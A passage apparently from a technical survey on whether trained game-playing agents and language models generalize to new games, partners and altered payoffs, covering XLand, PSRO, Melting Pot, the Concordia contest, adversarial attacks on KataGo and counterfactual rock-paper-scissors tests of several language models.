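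score(*π*) = min over *c* of *R*(*π*, *c*) ÷ max over *π*′ of min over *c* of *R*(*π*′, *c*),

where both the agents and the co-players can be random mixtures of those already trained. The top line is the agent's worst case. The bottom line is the best worst case that any mixture of trained agents can guarantee.

Suppose two trained agents, A and B, can each face either of two co-players. Agent A averages 600 against the first co-player and 200 against the second. Agent B averages 300 and 400. A's worst case is 200 and B's is 300, but choosing A one time in five and B otherwise guarantees an average of 360 against either co-player. Dividing each agent's worst case by 360 gives A a score of 0.56 and B a score of 0.83.

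The 360 is the value of a zero-sum game in which one side chooses which agent to send and the other side chooses the co-player. The calculation therefore involves a Nash equilibrium, but only in the choice among ready-made agents. This doesn't show that any of these agents plays an equilibrium strategy within XLand, and a new agent that plays better could change the equilibrium. The formula also selects the worst co-players for the agent, even for a goal that they might share.

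Stooke and colleagues sorted the scores from worst to best and reported percentiles up to the median, so an agent could not make up for total failure in some games by doing very well in others. A score of 0.8 at the 10th percentile means that the agent scores at least 0.8 in 90 percent of games.

### Results on held-out games

The main test set contained 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players. None of the games had appeared in training, even with the colours swapped. The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of the tasks. The researchers examined the rest and found that a human couldn't have solved them either. Most required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

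The agent's score was 0.82 at the 10th percentile and 1.12 at the median. Scores can exceed 1 in this test because the reference was a fixed collection of older agents. So the final agent usually did better than the best mixture of those agents, some of which had trained only on simpler versions of XLand.

There were also 42 hand-written tasks, many of them unlike anything the training program would normally generate. The agent earned some reward in 36 of them and averaged 585 out of a possible 900 across the set. Several were versions of familiar games:

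- In **Capture the Flag**, a player earns reward when both its own cube and its opponent's are on its home floor. The final agent usually fetched the opponent's cube and found its way back, whereas the best agent of the previous generation often got lost.
- In **Hide and Seek**, the agent hid by moving away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform. As seeker, it followed the hider closely. The earlier agent had stood still once the hider was in view.
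- In **Tag**, each player tries to keep an opponent from touching any floor by using the tagging gadget. The agent earned reward in both the two-player and three-player versions.

These are encouraging results for games the agent had never played, but the researchers describe the play without giving win rates against skilled opponents.

Three of the six failures involved reaching a difficult place, in some cases by building a ramp. The other three required the agent to steer another player. In the simplest of these, the co-player follows the agent around, and the agent earns reward when the co-player stands on a certain floor. The agent only had to lead the co-player there, but it never did. It couldn't see the co-player's goal, so it would have had to experiment to discover that the co-player was following it, and Stooke and colleagues report that it didn't. Predicting how another player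 will react to one's own moves is a basic part of strategic reasoning, so this failure seems more informative than the failures at ramp-building.

### How the agents responded to one another

The researchers saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent at different stages of training and had every copy play every other. In hide-and-seek, later copies were better in both roles. The researchers then calculated the equilibrium of a game in which each side chooses one of the 13 copies. At equilibrium, the choices were mostly the newest copies. The copies had never trained against one another or played hide-and-seek, though their training had included goals such as seeing another player, combined in other ways. Their competitive skill therefore appears to have transferred to a new game. But the test compared only copies of the same agent, and an opponent trained specifically to beat the final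 agent, like the one that defeated KataGo, might find weaknesses that none of these copies could exploit.

A second set of tasks had the cyclic structure of rock-paper-scissors. A player earns reward for holding a yellow sphere unless its co-player holds a yellow or purple one. In the same way, black counters purple, and yellow counters black. In one version, the co-player always tried to hold the yellow sphere. The previous generation's agent picked up a sphere more or less at random, and earned nothing when it chose black. The final agent took the yellow sphere from the co-player and kept it away, which earned reward and was clearly a reaction to the co-player's behavior. But neither agent deliberately picked up the purple sphere, the obvious best response, which would have earned reward without a struggle.

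The third probe tested whether agents avoid needless conflict. One player could score by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on its target floor, while the other needed the yellow one. With more training, the first player increasingly chose purple. Its average reward against a copy of itself did not rise, but copies from early in training earned less and less against later ones. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as learned conflict avoidance. However, they used a single world, and purple was always the uncontested colour in their game, so a growing preference for purple spheres could have produced the same pattern.

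The last probe was modelled on the game of Chicken, with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Dominate | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When the agent played a copy of itself, it cooperated more as training went on. It was more likely to choose to dominate when it played very early copies. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium under the payoffs in this table, because either player could switch to dominating and get 2 instead of 1. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player cooperates half the time, so by these payoffs a pair that cooperates more often than that is moving away from equilibrium.

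But the table doesn't match the rewards the agents received. The 2 stands for two ways of satisfying the goal, and XLand gives a reward of at most 1 per time step however many of them are satisfied. Cooperating therefore brings as much reward as dominating when the other player cooperates, and more when the other player dominates. Having two ways to satisfy the goal may make dominating easier, but it doesn't add a larger reward that would tempt agents away from cooperating. The trend towards cooperation is therefore weak evidence about how the agents would handle a real social dilemma, and it shouldn't count as a failure to find equilibrium.

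### Earning reward and playing an equilibrium

The fine-tuning experiment gives a rough idea of how far the agent was from a best response. Stooke and colleagues took a selection of the hand-written tasks and gave the agent about 30 more minutes of training on each. As a share of the 900-point maximum, average rewards were:

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 30 minutes | 9% |
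| General agent, no extra training | 39% |
| General agent after 30 minutes on the task | 77% |

The general training clearly helped, since an agent trained from scratch earned nothing on most of these tasks. With extra practice, the generally trained agent even learned to lead the follower to the right floor. But the gap between 39 and 77 percent means that the untuned agent's average regret on these tasks was at least 38 percent of the maximum reward.

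Some of that regret has nothing to do with strategy, because an XLand agent must also find its way around, recognise objects and handle them. The games researcher Julian Togelius, discussing a later DeepMind agent in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". An agent that understood a game perfectly could still lose by falling off a ledge. A payoff-matrix game requires none of these skills, so its regret figures are easier to interpret.

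A further difficulty is that XLand agents start each episode without knowing each other's goals, although they can watch what the others do. The networks in the previous section that saw only their own payoffs had similarly limited information, and they used the Naive rule, which ignores the opponent's incentives. To play an equilibrium, XLand agents would have to consider which goals the others might have and update that judgement during the episode. In general-sum games, they might also need to randomize their actions. Stooke and colleagues did not test for either behaviour or report exploitability.

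The paper describes the final agent's behaviour as working fairly well across many games but not optimal for any particular one. The agent tended to seek out other players whatever its goal was, and to tag any player holding an object it needed, whatever that player intended. These habits are sensible and resemble the rules of thumb that do surprisingly well in games with small payoff matrices.

The best evidence of strategic play is behaviour that depended on the other player's actions and helped the agent earn reward. For example, the agent followed a moving hider and took the yellow sphere from the co-player that wanted it. When the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, it scored almost as well as when it started afresh with the new goal. This shows that it responded to changes in its own payoffs, but the co-players in that test stood still, so the task did not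 require strategic reasoning.

### Learning a new game over several attempts

An XLand agent gets one two-minute attempt at each game. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team introduced a successor, AdA, that plays the same task several times and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. Unlike the earlier agents, AdA also receives its latest reward as an input. Its network's weights stay fixed during these attempts, so any improvement comes from what it remembers.

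The tasks have hidden rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and other objects appear. AdA typically tried different combinations until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80 percent of 1,000 held-out single-player tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

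The multi-player results are more limited. The team trained a separate version of AdA on a mixture of single-player and two-player tasks. In the two-player tasks, both players had the same goal, so the strategic problem was to settle on the same equilibrium. This version improved with extra attempts on almost 90 percent of its held-out tasks. On two-player tasks that one player could solve alone, AdA did much better with a copy of itself than with a partner that acted at random, and the two copies learned to divide the work.

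Dividing the work in an unfamiliar game is an achievement. But both players were copies of the same network, so the result is little evidence of how well AdA would play with unfamiliar partners, which the next section covers. The scores measure reward relative to a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. They don't measure how well AdA would do against an opponent trying to exploit it, and AdA never trained against one.

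### Regret in training and exploitability in testing

AdA's training uses regret to choose tasks. The team estimated how much better the agent could have done on each task, partly from errors in the agent's predictions, and gave priority to tasks with high estimates. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes MAESTRO, a method that extends this idea to competitive games. A map that is easy against one opponent may be hard against another, so MAESTRO keeps a separate list of high-regret maps for each co-player and trains the agent on high-regret pairs of map and co-player. The thesis reports tests of agents on human-designed levels of a laser-tag game and on Formula 1 tracks, all held out from training. Choosing training tasks by estimated regret may produce more robust agents, but it doesn't measure how exploitable the finished agent is in a new game.

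Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come much closer to measuring that in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*. They studied a chase on a network of streets, in which two pursuers try to get next to an evader. All players move at the same time and can see one another's positions. For the maps in the study, they could calculate an equilibrium in which no player needs to randomize and the pursuers always succeed.

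They trained agents on 76 generated maps. On each map, the agent played against the equilibrium opponent, and the training objective also pushed it towards the equilibrium move for its own side. They then tested the agents on ten unseen maps without further training. As a second check, they trained new evaders on each test map to beat the trained pursuers. The table gives the share of chases that ended in capture within 128 steps on five of the maps.

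| Test map | Pursuers who take the shortest path, against the equilibrium evader | Trained pursuers, against the equilibrium evader | Trained pursuers, against an evader trained to beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland Yard board | 0.17 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Times Square | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Big Ben | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Sagrada Família | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| The Bund | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

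The trained pursuers do far better than the simple rule of heading straight for the evader. On some maps they are close to equilibrium, but on others they are clearly exploitable. On the map of the Bund, in Shanghai, one evader escaped 44 percent of the time, whereas equilibrium pursuers would have caught it every time. The pursuers' true weaknesses are probably larger than the last column suggests. A best response would do at least as well as the equilibrium evader, but the specially trained evader did worse on three of these five maps, so it can't have been a best response there. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these evaders were hard to train.

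Lu and colleagues also found that performance on new maps fell sharply when they described each location by map coordinates instead of by its shortest-path distance to every player. Distances mean the same thing on every map, so a pursuit strategy based on them can carry over to new ones. Similarly, networks designed to ignore order did better on new payoff matrices.

This agent had advantages over the XLand agents, including a full view of the game and an equilibrium to learn from in training. Its new games also varied in fewer ways, because only the map changed while the rules and the players' goals stayed the same. Even so, its exploitability varied greatly between new maps, and average reward across many games would have hidden this variation.

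## Does training against many partners prepare agents for unfamiliar ones?

Many trained agents play badly when the other players change, even if the rules stay the same. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, in which a player scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.4 points between them, and swapped pairs scored 20.0. On the largest map, swapping partners reduced the score by 72 percent, from 20.2 to 5.7. In a game of collecting apples, where players had little need to react to each other, swapping partners made almost no difference.

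Each laser-tag agent had learned to respond to one particular partner. The obvious remedy is to train with more of them.

### Building a pool of opponents

In population-based training, a varied set of agents learn together or serve as one another's opponents and partners. The designer has to decide who should meet whom, and how often. Lanctot and colleagues' answer, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses game theory to choose the opponents:

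1. Start with a pool of one strategy for each player, usually random play.
2. Play every strategy in the pool against every other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table as a game. In the standard version, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture of the strategies in the pool.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new agent against opponents drawn from that mixture. The result is an approximate best response.
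5. Add the new agent to the pool and return to step 2. Stop when the new agent gains nothing.

A strategy in this table is usually a whole trained network rather than a single move. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the procedure with a small example, adding a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others, but by a smaller margin than they beat one another. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

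| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2/5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2/5 |
| Fourth | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

Suppose the pool starts with Rock. The best response is Paper, which earns 1, while the fourth action would earn 2/5. With Rock and Paper in the pool, the equilibrium is always to play Paper, so PSRO adds Scissors. The pool is now ordinary rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium mixes the three actions equally. Against that mixture, the fourth action earns 2/5 and the others earn 0, so PSRO adds the fourth action. No other action gains against it, so PSRO stops at the equilibrium of the full game.

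A variant called Rectified PSRO never finds the fourth action, because each agent trains only against opponents that it already beats or ties with. Rock therefore trains against an equal mixture of Rock and Scissors, against which Rock itself earns 1/2 and the fourth action only 2/5. The same happens for Paper and Scissors, so the variant stops at a mixture that loses 2/5 per round to anyone who plays the fourth action.

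With exact best responses, PSRO stops only when no strategy in the whole game can gain against the current mixture, which makes the mixture an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, it always reaches an equilibrium eventually, though in the worst case it must first add every strategy. Reinforcement learning weakens this guarantee in practice because training may miss a strategy that would gain, so a new agent's failure to gain doesn't prove that no such strategy exists.

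The guarantee also applies only to the game whose payoffs were used in training. If the fourth action lost 2/5 to each of the others instead of winning 2/5 from them, the equilibrium would be to mix Rock, Paper and Scissors equally. An agent trained on the original game would keep playing the fourth action and lose every round to any of the other three. PSRO would have to run again on the new game to find the new equilibrium.

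Even within one game, a best response to an equilibrium mixture may do poorly against other opponents. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in general-sum games it can fit one equilibrium too closely, and that in zero-sum games it may never have learned what to do in positions that equilibrium players don't reach. They therefore gave every strategy in the pool at least a small chance of appearing in training. The table shows the combined scores in laser tag for a faster, approximate version of PSRO.

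| Map | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, swapped partner | Approximate PSRO, own partner | Approximate PSRO, swapped partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Medium | 23.1 | 9.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| Large | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |

Swapping partners now lowered performance by 5.5 to 15 percent. But the unfamiliar partners had trained by the same method on the same map, so this is a mild test. Preparing agents for varied opponents can also leave them further from equilibrium than other training does. In a six-card version of poker, agents trained with PSRO or its approximation won more from fixed opponents than agents trained against an average of their own past play, but were also more exploitable.

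### Unfamiliar company in Melting Pot

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a much broader test of how agents cope with unfamiliar players. Each scenario in the test combines a physical game (its map, objects and rules) with a "background population" of other players. Agents can practise in the physical game for any length of time, but they meet the background population only in the test.

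*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the original suite from 21 games and about 85 scenarios to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Some games are purely competitive or purely cooperative, but most mix the two. Several turn a payoff matrix into a game of movement. In the rock-paper-scissors version, players walk around collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and what they carry determines their mixed strategy when they meet. A player with three rocks and one paper plays rock with a weight of 3/4. A player who notices what an opponent is collecting can prepare a best response.

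The agents under test are the minority in *visitor* scenarios and the majority in *resident* scenarios, with background players making up the rest. In one visitor scenario, 16 players plant and eat berries. Each of the three colours slows the ripening of the other two, so berries ripen fastest overall when one colour dominates. Each player gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The four visitors prefer red, but the twelve background players tend to plant green, so the visitors have to accept green to do well. In a third kind of test, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what happens when everyone behaves like it.

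Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with three reinforcement-learning methods, usually for a billion steps per agent. They also trained "prosocial" versions, which were rewarded for the group's average payoff instead of their own. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, scaled so that 0 usually corresponds to an agent that acts at random and 1 to an agent trained directly on the test scenario.

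The three methods did about equally well in mixed-motive games. Agapiou and colleagues later found that the method that had averaged lowest across all games now ranked highest, probably because they had added a component that helps it handle rewards of very different sizes. The ranking therefore seems to reflect engineering details as much as any method's ability to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners.

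Prosocial agents did better than selfish ones in some games and worse in others. In the 2021 versions of the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, two of the three prosocial methods matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random with unfamiliar players. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, where players must stop eating berries to clean a shared river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. In the 2022 tests, prosocial agents also did best in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The reversal in the stag hunt is hard to interpret because both the training set-up and the suite had changed. No method produced agents that reliably switched between selfishness and generosity.

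Some of the scores are also misleading. In a coin-collecting game, random play did so badly that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent background players. Because the opponents are fixed, even a high score is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. In three groups of games, including rock-paper-scissors, the 2022 agents scored close to random play with unfamiliar players.

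*Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses entries to a later Melting Pot contest. A score above 1 means that an entry did better than the best baseline agent in the 2022 study, and a score below 0 means that it did worse than the worst. A score above 1 is more impressive in some scenarios than in others, since in several even agents trained directly on the test had done no better than random. The paper uses the scores to profile the entries' abilities in different aspects of cooperation, which an overall average would hide.

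### More partners or more places to meet them?

XLand's training varied both the games and the other players, so its results don't show which kind of variety helped. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, varied them separately in four games:

- **HarvestPatch**, in which six players share apples that stop growing back if the players pick a patch bare.
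- **Traffic Navigation**, in which eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding.
- **Overcooked**, in which two players cook together for a shared reward.
- **Capture the Flag**, in which two teams of two compete.

In one experiment, agents trained by self-play on between 1 and 10,000 generated maps, called levels, and then played on 100 held-out levels. In all four games, agents trained on more levels performed better on the held-out ones. With about 1,000 training levels, they performed almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

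In the other experiment, agents trained on a single level in groups of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and also 16 for Capture the Flag. They then played that level with agents from other groups. In all four games, two members of a larger group were more likely to choose different actions in the same situation. This diversity improved results only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In the other two games, agents that had trained only with copies of themselves did as well as agents from groups of eight.

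The table gives Elo ratings for Capture the Flag. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four. The two experiments use separate scales, so their ratings can't be compared.

| Training levels | Rating on held-out levels | | Group size | Rating on the training level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | | 1 | 751 |
| 10 | 773 | | 2 | 936 |
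| 100 | 1,248 | | 4 | 1,042 |
| 1,000 | 1,349 | | 8 | 1,123 |
| 10,000 | 1,369 | | 16 | 1,145 |

Training on more varied levels can also hurt an agent's performance. In Overcooked and Capture the Flag, agents did best on their original training level after training on an intermediate number of levels. In HarvestPatch, agents trained on one level who joined a group trained on 10,000 earned the most, and agents trained on 10,000 levels who joined a group trained on one earned the least. A plausible explanation is that broad training made agents more restrained, which benefited greedy newcomers. If so, broad training for a mixed-motive game may help an agent's partners more than the agent itself.

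Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that variety of levels could substitute for variety of partners. McKee and colleagues had not tested this, because their second experiment tested new partners on a familiar level. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues began with a simple game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn reward when they stand on different goal squares. Agents trained by self-play on one layout settle on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and fail with partners who learned the opposite one.

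Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent to respond to a pool of self-play agents saved at various stages of their learning, handles this better. The resulting agent copes with both conventions but fails when the goals move. Jha and colleagues instead used plain self-play and moved the starting positions and goals in every episode. On a layout held out from training, their agent scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, while a player that always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955. The agent probably did well because a convention like "red goes up" is useless when the goals keep moving, so it had to learn to watch where its partner was going.

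They then scaled the idea up to Overcooked, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Every method used 3 billion training steps. The fictitious co-play and E3T agents each trained on a single kitchen. E3T makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict the partner's actions. The cross-environment agents trained on generated kitchens that excluded the five standard ones.

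With unfamiliar AI partners, the cross-environment agents did better on average in the five standard kitchens than the specialists, even though the specialists had trained there. In 100 new kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero, but these specialists had been given no reason to learn any kitchen except their own. The result shows that training with varied partners can't replace training in varied kitchens. It doesn't show how well a method that used both would do.

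The results with human partners were less one-sided. Eighty people played in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. Teams with the cross-environment agent scored higher than those with fictitious co-play, but lower than those with E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But players rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and it bumped into players less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent learned giving way as a general norm across many kitchens, and that adapting to people who play badly may lower its score.

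A habit of giving way does little harm in Overcooked, where players have no conflict of interest, but an opponent could exploit it in a game like Chicken. Self-play may also need this kind of help mainly in cooperative games. As Jha and colleagues point out, each player in a zero-sum game gains by finding the other's weaknesses, which keeps producing new situations to learn from. Two cooperating agents have no reason to try another convention once they have found one that works.

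### Language-model agents among strangers

The 2024 Concordia contest applied Melting Pot's approach to agents built on language models, which talk and act in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show whose contestants play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt.

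All the teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They wrote the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and determine what to ask the model. Teams could first test their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the agents in 14 held-out scenarios that differed from the public ones in time, place, number of players and background characters.

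The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Average scores ranged widely and came close to 0.9 in one scenario. The agents had particular trouble when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

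Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting, which here would come from people adjusting code rather than an algorithm adjusting weights. The model may also explain much of the low scores, since it sometimes produced irrelevant output and was far weaker than today's leading models. The contest is therefore better evidence that success in familiar social situations can fail to carry over to unfamiliar ones than it is of current language models' abilities. It also doesn't test equilibrium play, because the organisers designed most scenarios to reward agents for finding opportunities for mutual gain.

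### Superhuman Go programs and the positions they misjudge

Go should be a favourable case for self-play because it is a two-player zero-sum game in which both players can see the whole board. Idealised forms of self-play provably approach a Nash equilibrium in such games. An equilibrium player that played black and white equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. KataGo, which was trained only on Go, won less than 3 percent of its games against the adversary described in the first section, so it is far from equilibrium.

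Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. In PSRO's terms, they were looking for a best response to a single strategy. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. Examining more positions per move helps KataGo somewhat, but the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million.

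Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A ranking by average strength would miss this cycle. Self-play had never produced an opponent that steered the game towards such rings of stones, so training did little to teach KataGo to judge them correctly.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with the attack already under way. This stopped the original adversary almost completely. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved networks. They also tried a stronger defence of their own, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds.

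| Defended program | Attack | Positions the program examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricking it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another version of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
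| Defender after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The defences made the programs harder to beat, particularly when they had more time to calculate. But the separately trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. Tseng and colleagues also trained a professional-level program with a different type of neural network. It too lost to ring attacks, so the network's design is unlikely to be the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program training against a copy of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

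The nine-round defence resembles PSRO in adding a newly trained opponent each time, but it lacks PSRO's guarantee because the defender trained against the latest attacker and itself, not against the solution of a game among all the strategies found so far. Nine rounds also cover only a tiny part of what is possible in Go. The final defender could beat the attackers from all eight earlier rounds and still lose to a ring of a slightly different shape. Once human players know to watch for a surrounded ring, they find the variants about equally easy to defend against, whereas the networks seem to learn each variant more or less separately.

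## Do language models change their play when a familiar game is altered?

The attacks on KataGo steered it into positions slightly outside its experience. Experimenters can test language models similarly by changing a few words or numbers in a famous game, such as the prisoner's dilemma or rock-paper-scissors. In the original version, a model may simply recall the usual answer.

A model that calculates should ignore new names and respond to new payoffs, while one that relies on recall may follow the associations of the new names and should play as before when only the payoffs change. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues describe such changes as informal causal experiments and found that language models often failed to adjust to altered versions of tasks.

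Changing a game's payoffs is informative only if the model wasn't already choosing the action that the change makes best. This matters for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Tripling one payoff in rock-paper-scissors

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) altered both games in several ways and had language models play each version repeatedly. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, Paper wins 3 points from Rock instead of 1. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

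| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Paper | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Rock then earns *s* − 3*p* on average, Paper earns 3*r* − *s*, and Scissors earns *p* − *r*. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and at equilibrium all three expressions must equal 0. Therefore *p* = *r* and *s* = 3*r*, so the equilibrium is to play Rock 1/5 of the time, Paper 1/5 and Scissors 3/5.

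Scissors is the only action whose payoffs stayed the same, yet its equilibrium probability nearly doubles, because the bigger prize makes Paper more tempting and Scissors beats Paper. Paper's equilibrium probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5, even though Georgousis and colleagues write that players should shift towards the actions with higher rewards, which seems to mean Paper. A player who keeps choosing evenly among the three actions loses an average of 2/3 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays Paper, or 16 points over a 24-round match.

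Georgousis and colleagues report that many models still played each move about equally often in this version. The models' point totals are weak evidence of whether any of them found the new equilibrium. Two copies of the same model should average about zero however they play, and any strategy averages zero against an equilibrium opponent. Some models scored highly against a program that repeats a fixed cycle of moves, but a player can do this without noticing the tripled payoff, because Paper is still the best reply to a predictable Rock.

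### Reversing what beats what

Georgousis and colleagues got a much clearer result from a different alteration. They kept the names and reversed every rule, so that Rock beats Paper, Paper beats Scissors and Scissors beats Rock. The prompt stated these rules. A model that kept using the ordinary rules would lose with every move that would normally win.

They tested six models, running two of them both with and without a built-in reasoning mode. In some prompts they asked only for a move, and in others they asked the model to think step by step first. The table shows average scores against the program that repeats a cycle. Winning every round scores 24 points, and random play averages 0.

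| Model | Usual rules, plain prompt | Reversed rules, plain prompt | Usual rules, step-by-step prompt | Reversed rules, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6.0 | −4.4 | 3.8 | −9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.6 | −12.4 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning mode | 19.6 | 2.2 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 19.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning mode | 19.2 | −7.2 | 19.8 | 12.8 |
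| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | 12.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | 19.0 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −1.0 | −6.2 |

With the plain prompt, every score is positive under the usual rules, and all but one are negative under the reversed rules. If the reversal had only made the models' choices random, they would have scored around zero. Scores well below zero suggest that the models detected the pattern and then often picked the action that would have won under the usual rules.

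The most extreme case is Mistral Large in a set-up that sampled several answers and played the most common one. In the ordinary game, it won all 24 rounds in each of its two matches. When the rules were reversed and a payoff was tripled, it scored −40 in both matches, the score a player would get by losing every round to a program that uses the three moves equally often.

The step-by-step prompt restored good play for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, but the other four models still lost. Built-in reasoning alone wasn't enough. Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode scored −7.2 with the plain prompt, and DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before answering, lost with both prompts. The paper lists a limit of 50 output tokens per reply, roughly 40 words, which may have cut some of this reasoning short. Each average comes from only five matches, and some scores varied widely (Claude Sonnet 3.7's average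 of 8.8 in reasoning mode has a standard deviation of 17.3), so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

### Turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

Georgousis and colleagues used these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

They then swapped the 4s and the 6s, so that mutual cooperation pays 6 each and a lone defector gets 4. Cooperating is now better against a cooperator (6 rather than 4), but defecting is still better against a defector (2 rather than 1). This makes the game a stag hunt, with two pure equilibria.

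This game is an easier stag hunt than the one described earlier. A player loses 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation and 1 by abandoning mutual defection, so the products that determine risk dominance are 4 and 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore risk-dominant as well as better for both players, although the paper describes mutual defection as the risk-dominant choice. A player should cooperate unless it thinks the other's probability of cooperating is below 1/3.

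The researchers also replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Stag" and "Hare", with and without the change in payoffs. The table shows how often models cooperated (or chose "Stag") over 16 rounds against a copy of themselves, rounded to the nearest 10 percent. Both copies used the plain prompt.

| Model | Dilemma payoffs, usual names | Dilemma payoffs, new names | Stag hunt payoffs, usual names | Stag hunt payoffs, new names |
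|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with or without reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning mode | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

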